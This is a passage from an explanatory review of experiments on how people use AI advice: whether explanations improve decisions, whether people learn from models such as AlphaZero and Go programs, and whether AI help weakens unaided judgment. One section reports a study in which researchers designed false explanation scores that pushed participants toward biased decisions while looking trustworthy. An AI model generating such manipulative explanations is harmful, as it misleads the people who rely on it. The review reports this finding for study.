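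The model in this experiment had been right about 76% of the time, and participants knew this. They would have done better by following it more, but seeing the explanation didn't lead them to. Perhaps they had already made up their minds when they saw the answer. So explanations don't always increase agreement with a model, even when more agreement would help.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

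The explanations in most of these experiments were highlighted words or short notes. Language models can write out a line of reasoning, which might be more useful to an expert. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed an answer instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without a model. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

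| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than those without help. But their 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. A better estimate of what the reasoning added is the 7.2-point difference between them and the radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis. That estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

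Some of this difference came from better advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation, and GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning and 15 without. That one extra right answer is worth five percentage points. Radiologists accepted roughly 90% of GPT-4's right answers, so if they would all have missed that case without the right advice, the better advice alone could account for about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

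The list did badly partly for the same reason. The right diagnosis came first in 13 cases and second in three more, so radiologists who trusted the first item got worse advice than the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five also looks complete, which may discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

To allow for these differences, Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, in both the diagnosis and the explanation. On these cases, radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with a plain diagnosis, 95.8% with a list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and radiologists did at least as well with the list.

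This result isn't conclusive, because matching removes the cases in which the format could make the most difference. The remaining cases were also fairly easy, since radiologists got 77.6% of them right without help. In a different analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than both other formats.

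Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with this reasoning, compared with between 63% and 80% of wrong diagnoses at the top of a list. But they accepted only 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses that came with almost no explanation, so the figures show a benefit from reasoning only in comparison with the list.

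They also did not seem to check the reasoning closely. They accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. Some may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and ignored the text.

Step-by-step reasoning was the best of the three formats for a hospital to use, whatever the cause of its advantage. However, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so even the best format didn't produce synergy. The version of GPT-4 was from early 2024. A newer model might give equally good answers in every format, and then any difference between formats would come only from reading the explanation.

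### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the answer. Its main example is a maze. Suppose a model's answer is that the maze has a way out, and its explanation is a line drawn from the start to the exit. Finding the route might take a long search, but anyone can quickly see whether the line goes through a wall. Many mathematical puzzles are also hard to solve but easy to check.

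If people could check every answer perfectly, they would accept all of the model's right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves:

$$\text{accuracy} = m + (1-m)\,h$$

The person who is right 55% of the time would then reach 93% with the 85% accurate model, instead of the 79% they got by following it more often at random. The person who is right 75% of the time would reach 91% with the 65% accurate model, instead of dropping to 67%. These figures assume that the cases the model gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others. So an explanation that people can check helps whether the model is more or less accurate than they are.

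The same kind of explanation may let people check the model's answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the model highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the model might highlight a sentence praising the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out, so the explanation saves no work.

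A check may also show that the model's explanation is wrong without showing what the right answer is. If the model's line through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. The person then has to solve the maze from scratch to find out.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the model's answer. In all five where it did, people and the model together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three people seemed to do as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known. They also count a study of trivia players as a success, although Bansal and colleagues had listed it as one where people using the model did worse than the model alone.

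If Fok and Weld are right, explanations will be of little use in many of the tasks where models have a large lead. In a discovering task, the correct answer depends on an event that the person can't see, so even a perfectly faithful account of the model's reasoning wouldn't let them verify its answer. Shading the word "Chicago" in a hotel review shows what influenced the model, but the reader can't use it to confirm that the writer never stayed at the hotel. Similarly, a judge deciding on bail can't check a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet.

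### The effort of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people may as well do the task themselves or trust the model. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

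In five studies with a total of 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated model that was right exactly 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. The drawn route didn't reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced over-reliance and participants were more accurate.

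The other studies supported the same account. Over-reliance fell less when the route appeared as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to follow. Offering participants more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. People therefore don't inevitably accept the explanations they see, and some of the disappointing results elsewhere may have occurred because the explanations took too much work to check.

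However, checking was unusually reliable in the maze studies. Whenever the model was wrong, its route went through a wall, so a careful participant could always find the mistake. A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with reasoning that contains no visible error.

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides the best recent evidence that written reasoning can help people judge answers. The researchers gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

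| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and its probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, participants were more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the improvement didn't come only from agreeing with it more often. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can check them, since a reader can compare an argument about a logic question with the text of the question. It also shows that checkability depends on how good the explanation is. The expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment concerned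 the same kind of question but helped much less.

This result is promising, but each group had only 20 people and each person saw only four wrong answers, so a few revealing explanations could have accounted for much of the difference. Even the best group left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

The same approach did not work on visual puzzles. In another experiment, with a model that was right 60% of the time, people solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the model's answer. There was no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities instead, but this difference could be due to chance. A written argument is probably harder to compare with a grid of shapes than with a paragraph of text.

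Citing outside sources is another way to make an answer checkable. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without literature search and other tools, along with an older model. Three physicians assessed 315 medical cases. In one case, o3 without tools recommended adenosine, the standard treatment, for a woman with asthma and a racing heartbeat. With tools, it recommended verapamil instead after finding a guideline, which a doctor can look up, that warns against adenosine for people with asthma.

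The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They ranked its answer as the one they would most rely on in 95% of the cases where it was right, compared with 47% for the version without tools. But they also ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers first, only slightly less than the 27.4% for the version without tools.

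These rankings are weaker evidence than decisions would be. The physicians were choosing among three answers, so a right answer could come first because the other two were worse. The version with tools was also right more often, in 35% of cases compared with 22%, so some of the extra trust may come from better answers rather than more visible evidence.

### Explanations as persuasion

People can find an explanation convincing even when they can't check it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining whether they are accurate or consistent. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a person's trust in the model is low, because that is when more agreement is most likely to help.

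*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed how much an explanation can influence people when the model's recommendation stays the same. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw a model's recommendation and scores for how much each fact or word had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict how people would respond to different scores, then used it to design false scores that would push people towards a chosen decision while still appearing to support the model's recommendation.

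One version was designed to make people treat groups unequally, for example by predicting high incomes for men and low ones for women. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and the result for the fourth, toxicity, was borderline. Yet participants rated the false explanations just as transparent and useful as the real ones, so an organisation can't find out whether its explanations are sound by asking the people who use them.

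In another version, Li and Yin used false scores to push people towards the answer that was most likely to be right. Accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. But the participants hadn't learned to judge the model's recommendations. Li and Yin had worked out the target answers beforehand with a statistical method that combined the model's output with people's independent judgments. An organisation with that method could use its answers directly, without misleading anyone.

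Explanations can also make people more likely to reject a more accurate model's recommendations. In a study that Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of information relevant to the task. They suspected the model of bias, a reasonable concern, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. If the model is more accurate than the people it advises, extra overrides that are no better chosen will usually lower accuracy, just as extra agreement raises it.

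## Can explanations teach people what the model has found?

Explanations can teach people some of what a model has found, but the evidence is much stronger for board game experts than for people making ordinary predictions. Online workers who studied a model's explanations of fake hotel reviews remained far less accurate than the model. Chess grandmasters and professional Go players seem to have learned more, perhaps because they could work out for themselves why the model's moves were good.

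People have learned from the model if they perform better without its help and the improvement lasts. Most of the experiments in the previous section can't show this, because participants could see the explanation while they decided.

An algorithmic advantage gives people something to learn, because the model uses patterns they don't already know. But people often lack the background to make sense of a pattern they have never noticed, which makes it hard to learn. For example, the word "Chicago" suggests a fake hotel review because reviews of imagined stays tend to be vague about places, but highlighting the word doesn't explain this. A reader who knows the reason can look for the same vagueness in reviews that never mention Chicago, and can see when the pattern should fail. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific point of comparison.

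In an emulating task, where the correct answers come from people, readers already have the background they need, so explanations mainly help them find the model's faults. If a model files an article about a basketball player's divorce under sport and highlights "basketball", an editor can easily see what went wrong. But explanations may expose some faults better than others. In an experiment on toxic comments that Lai and colleagues describe, explanations led people to flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones. The experimenters suspected that people find it easier to dismiss a highlighted phrase than to notice a toxic phrase the model has missed.

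### What an explanation can convey

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might learn about a task and a model.

| What the person understands | Definition | In the fake-review task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's true boundary | $f(x)$, the correct answer for each case $x$ | Which reviews are fake |
| The model's boundary | $g(x)$, the model's answer for each case | Which reviews the model labels as fake |
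| The model's errors | $z(x)$, which is 1 where $f(x) \neq g(x)$ and 0 elsewhere | Which reviews the model gets wrong |

In a yes-or-no task, anyone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues prove two results about explanations that come from the model alone, as highlighted words do. An explanation can help people predict the model's answer if they can't see it. Once they can see the answer, an explanation can't improve their understanding of which answers are correct or where the model errs unless they already know something about the task. The proof of the second result assumes that the model gives the best answer it can. Its answer then already reflects all the evidence available to the model about the case, so the explanation adds no evidence about whether that answer is right.

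They illustrate this with an imaginary alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding any human language. When a model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of letters goes with the label "sport", but it can't tell when the label is wrong. An explanation might show that the model's answer was a close call, but the alien would still do best to follow that answer because it has no other basis for deciding. Synergy in a discovering task is therefore impossible without some human intuition about the task.

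These limits are less discouraging for learning than they sound. The second result is about people who can see the model's answer and could copy it. When people no longer have the model, even the alien's kind of knowledge is valuable. Someone who could reproduce the fake-review model's answers from memory, without knowing why they were right, would be far more accurate than most people. But that person couldn't do better than the model, and would repeat its mistakes on reviews from other cities.

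To do better than the model, people have to combine its explanation with their own knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that could help. One is about relevance, such as the belief that a person's race should have no bearing on a prediction about reoffending. The other is about mechanism, such as the belief that more education makes reoffending less likely. A person who sees that a prediction conflicts with either kind of intuition has some reason to doubt the prediction.

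Such intuitions can also block learning. In these reviews, the word "Chicago" is good evidence of whether a review is fake, but Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a word that people would recognise as irrelevant. A reader who trusts that intuition will reject the model's answer just when the model has found something new. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a second role for explanations, expanding people's intuitions so that they understand later cases differently. Learning from the model requires this, but their theory doesn't explain how to achieve it.

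They also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and a highlight on one of the two facts. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so ordinary intuitions were of little use. Those participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for the others. This fits the idea that people follow a model when they have no basis for judging it. But the comparison is hard to trust, because an appendix lists agreement rates of only 39% to 49% for the same group on every type of profile, and those can't average 70.6%.

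In the same experiment, people who believed that education matters more than age agreed with the same predictions 90.7% of the time when the highlight was on education and 83.6% when it was on age. So people are somewhat more willing to accept an answer when its explanation matches what they already believe. The study measured agreement and not accuracy, but the result suggests that people are less likely to accept a model's discovery when it surprises them.

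### Tutorials on fake reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan tested whether people could learn the model's patterns from a short tutorial before judging reviews. They compared five tutorials, all based on the simple model that adds up weights for individual words.

| Tutorial | What participants studied |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | Six rules from research papers, for example that genuine reviews say more about the layout of rooms |
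| Random examples | Ten reviews chosen at random |
| Broad-coverage examples | Ten reviews chosen to include as many of the model's important words as possible |
| Spaced repetition | Ten reviews chosen so that important words came up again at least three reviews later |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | The rules, then the ten spaced-repetition reviews, then the rules again |

In the tutorials with examples, participants first guessed whether each review was genuine. They then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the ten words that most influenced it. Words that suggested a fake were in red, and words that suggested a genuine review were in green.

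In the first experiment, 480 online workers each judged 20 new reviews with no help. One group had no tutorial, and the other five each had one of the tutorials above. After training, participants were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the model. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. Carefully selecting the examples had no detectable benefit. Only two participants outscored the model on their 20 reviews.

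Participants thought more highly of the tutorials than these results justify. Nearly three-quarters of those who had a tutorial called it useful, as did 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples.

In the second experiment, another 480 workers all had the combined tutorial but received different amounts of live help while judging the reviews. Without live help, they were again right about 60% of the time. Highlights in a single colour, which don't show whether a word suggests a fake or a genuine review, made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy didn't significantly improve on that.

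Lai and colleagues welcome this because participants did as well with coloured highlights as with the model's answer, and so kept more control over the decision. But the extra ten points are hardly a sign of learning, since people can often guess the model's answer by comparing the amounts of red and green. Participants who studied the same tutorial but didn't see the colours still scored 60%.

Of the 320 participants who saw coloured highlights, 26 (8.1%) outscored the model. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for synergy, but luck could produce a similar number. Someone with 70% accuracy would outscore a model with 86% accuracy in about 7% of 20-review tests, if their mistakes were independent.

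A third experiment, also with 480 people, tested whether people learn more from the explanations of a more accurate model. BERT, a more complex language model, was more accurate than the simple one, but participants did better with tutorials and live highlights from the simple model. One version of BERT's highlights used attention values, which show how much weight the model gives a word but not which answer the word supports. Another version used LIME, which can show which answer a word supports because it fits a simple model to BERT's behaviour on reviews similar to the one in question. Participants did better with LIME than with attention values, but not as well as with the simple model.

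The likely reason is that ten coloured words summarise a model that adds up word weights better than one in which each word's effect depends on the rest of the text. So the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one to learn from, and an organisation might reasonably use one model for predictions and a simpler one for training its staff. All the participants had live highlights, so this experiment can't show which model's patterns people would remember without them.

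Lai and colleagues also watched 16 graduate students go through the tutorials and judge reviews while thinking aloud. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the words had those colours, and made up reasons to help them remember. Another student decided that genuine reviewers wouldn't take the time to write more than about five lines. Some found a real pattern without having read the guidelines, for example that fake reviews lack specific detail.

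Memorised words are of little use beyond these hotels. An invented reason may be worse than none, because a person who believes it will apply it to reviews that the model would have judged correctly.

The missing reasons can't be the whole problem, because the guidelines did tell participants what kinds of detail to look for, yet worked no better than random examples. Students who had studied the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember. The tutorials were also very short, with a minimum of 30 seconds for the guidelines and ten seconds for each example. The model was right on every example that participants studied, so they had no practice at noticing when its patterns fail.

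Lai and colleagues suggest asking people to propose their own theories and test them on the model, for instance by deleting a word from a review to see whether the model's answer changes. This would be a good way to learn the model's boundary. People would also need the correct answers for reviews from other places to find out whether a theory is true of fake reviews in general.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

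Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already use, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

The method starts from the program's own choices. When AlphaZero considers a position, it looks ahead along many possible lines of play and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains this preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for a list of numbers $v$ that satisfies

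$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the line that AlphaZero preferred, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept as simple as possible.

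This search produces many candidates, most of them of no use to a student, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It learned faster from these positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

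A second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the first set than from the second, which ruled out 27.1% of the remaining candidates. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but people may still have thought of it before.

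The grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and afterward solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
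| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster improved by just one puzzle. Together they appear to have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after.

The study by Schut and colleagues also had no control group. They compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier score on different puzzles, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as that the right answer in this study was likely to be a surprising move. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers made that comparison when they taught the concepts to the network, but not when they taught them to people.

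The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in one move. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first using the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the pushed pawn made one of Black's plans less effective and gave White a target to attack. The same player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept, but then found two in four new ones.

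Like the highlight on "Chicago", AlphaZero's lines of play came without reasons. The grandmaster worked out the reason from years of experience with pawns and bishops, and could check it by playing out the position without the pawn move.

Even players at this level sometimes failed to learn a concept. One grandmaster, before studying the concept of giving up material for space, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on it, but after studying it he or she rejected AlphaZero's move in another such puzzle. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on familiar principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, which AlphaZero gives less weight.

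### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people and a much longer period. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Strong programs became available to other players over the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

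They judged each move with KataGo, another superhuman program. If KataGo's best move gave a player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gave 49%, the move scored 97 out of 100. The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Professionals play without a program's help, so this improvement is better evidence of learning than most laboratory results are.

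Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move outside a known sequence was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was less than 0.1 points worse, because these moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

The obvious objection is that players had simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

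- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the other 60% rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if they dated from before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked about as novel.

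These tests make it very unlikely that players only recited whole openings, but they are weaker at ruling out that players memorised smaller patterns. A board that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar arrangement in one corner, and Go players have always studied such corner sequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo's successor rediscovered the standard human sequences, then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players now study and use the program's sequences. A player could also have memorised a different program's preferred move, which would count as a departure from KataGo's.

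Still, knowing a corner sequence isn't enough to play well. A professional has to decide which sequence suits the rest of the board and what to do when the opponent answers unexpectedly. Improvement well into the game suggests that players had learned at least some of this judgment.

The study is observational, and Shin and colleagues leave open how the programs improved play and whether more novel play contributed. But it is very unlikely that something else raised the quality of play just as superhuman programs appeared. Explanations in the usual sense may have contributed little to the improvement. Players could enter any position into a program, try their own idea, and see how much worse off it would leave them.

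### Making people work out the answer

Most people who get advice from a model are trying to make a decision rather than to learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) examined whether they learn anything while doing so. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each participant answered three questions about each of eight nutrition facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. One question tested what they already knew, one came with help, and one tested what they had learned.

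| Help on the middle question | Participants | Better decisions with help | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

In a study by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who had no help and were told only whether their answer was right. This was true even when they had to make their own choice first. People did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer from it. Gajos and Mamykina think that a recommendation lets people act without thinking the explanation through.

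Leaving out the recommendation could lead to worse decisions when the model is more accurate than the person. In this experiment, people with only the explanation still made better decisions than people with no help, because a fact such as the one about avocados is almost enough to answer the question. In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, by contrast, shading words without showing the model's answer helped only slightly. Explanations can replace recommendations only if people can work out the recommendation from the explanation.

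The nutrition experiments were an easy case in other ways. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, nutritionists already knew the facts, and participants took the final test in the same session. The experiments show how people can learn a fact they can understand, which is only part of learning what a model has found.

An explanation can also teach more if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a task where people chose an exercise for someone. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make.

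Their system has four parts. One model makes the recommendation, and a second predicts what an average person would choose. A third part finds where the two choices differ, and a language model turns those differences into text with some background knowledge. For example, if most people would choose running for someone with bad knees, the explanation of why swimming is better could focus on joint strain and leave out benefits that both exercises share.

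In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative, improved participants' unaided decisions significantly more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy while the AI was helping. Explanations that used a person's likely choice as the alternative also seemed to teach more than those that used a random one, but this difference was only marginally significant. When participants were asked for their actual choice first and the AI's choice was contrasted with that, they learned no more than when the explanation used a predicted choice, and they felt less competent and less in control.

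Buçinca and colleagues show that people can learn even with a recommendation in view, which Gajos and Mamykina had not found. The explanations in the nutrition study were also contrastive, since they compared the two meals, but they stated the same fact whatever the participant believed. Predicting the participant's likely mistake may explain why the results differed, but the two studies also used different tasks, so only a direct comparison could settle it. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

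Studies in education also test people after the AI's help is removed. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) reports that physics undergraduates who used an AI tutor designed for particular lessons scored higher on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class. But high-school students who practised mathematics with general-purpose AI did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. A tutor for established physics has an advantage over a model of fake reviews because its designers already know why the right answers are right.

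### What the successes share

In the successful cases, people could connect what they saw to something they already understood. The grandmasters knew what a weak pawn is, and the people judging meals knew what an avocado is. Most people judging reviews had never thought about how an imagined hotel stay differs from a real one, so they couldn't connect "Chicago" to anything they knew.

People also had to use the information to work something out. The grandmasters had to figure out the purpose of AlphaZero's moves, and people who saw only a fact about nutrition had to apply it to the meals in front of them. Guessing first was not enough, since participants in the fake-review tutorials and the second nutrition experiment did that too.

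The board games also had an advantage that may be hard to reproduce. Their rules are exact, so a player who thinks of a reason for a move can test it within minutes on any number of positions. Someone with a theory about fake reviews would need new reviews whose origin is known. A judge with a theory about bail would have to wait months for outcomes, and those exist only for released defendants.

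Schut and colleagues hope that doctors will one day learn from more accurate diagnostic models as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Doctors have the background knowledge that the online workers lacked, so they could often suggest why a new sign on a scan might matter. But they could also think of a convincing reason for a sign that reflects only a quirk of one hospital's scanner. They would need to check the sign in patients from other hospitals, perhaps with years of follow-up, to know whether it was real.

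## Does help from a better model weaken people's own judgment?

People who have just had help from AI often do worse on their own than people who never had it. Randomised experiments have found this with fractions, reading questions and a programming exercise. It is much less clear that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where one study found a marked drop in doctors' unaided performance and a later, larger study found none.

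Weaker judgment can reduce accuracy because models make mistakes and are not always available. The person who makes the final decision is there partly to catch those mistakes, which takes skill. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes and wrongly overrides 30 of its right answers, so she gets ten more cases right than the model alone. If her skill declines and she corrects only 25 mistakes while still wrongly overriding 30 right answers, she gets five fewer right than the model alone. She might then sensibly stop overriding the model, which would make her final decision a formality.

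### Lost skill, missing skill and withdrawn effort

A person may do badly without the model because a skill has faded from lack of use. They may also never have learned the skill, because the model did the work they would have learned from. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort. The difference matters because a radiologist who has stopped looking carefully can start again immediately, while one who never learned to read a scan would have to learn first.

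Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that covers all of these possibilities. For a case at time $t$, it is the average over decision-makers of

$$Y(\text{advice before } t, \text{ none at } t) - Y(\text{no advice at any time})$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of the case. If higher values of $Y$ are better, a negative skilling effect means that people who lose the model do worse than if they had never had it. The number alone doesn't explain why. If a skill has faded, people should fall below their own earlier level. If they have failed to acquire a skill, they may improve and still end up behind people who practised without help. Withdrawn effort should show up in skipped questions and hurried answers.

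Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating the effect of advice on people's own judgment by randomly assigning some people to have advice throughout, some to have none, and others to start or stop receiving it at different times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants in total. In the first experiment, two groups worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed it without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems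 alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the start, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table shows results on the final three questions, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
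|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a starting test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fraction experiments, people with GPT-5 had solved more problems than the others while they had it. Afterwards they solved fewer.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. This rule excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on the starting test, taken before anyone had help. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

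These results are poor evidence that skills fade, because adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Lack of practice is a more plausible cause, since people without AI had worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the solution whenever they were wrong. People who had used AI probably also tried less hard. In each experiment, the extra skipped questions could account for only about half of the gap. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect less practice or less care. A doctor or judge would have more reason to keep trying than someone paid a fixed amount. We also don't know whether the effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately.

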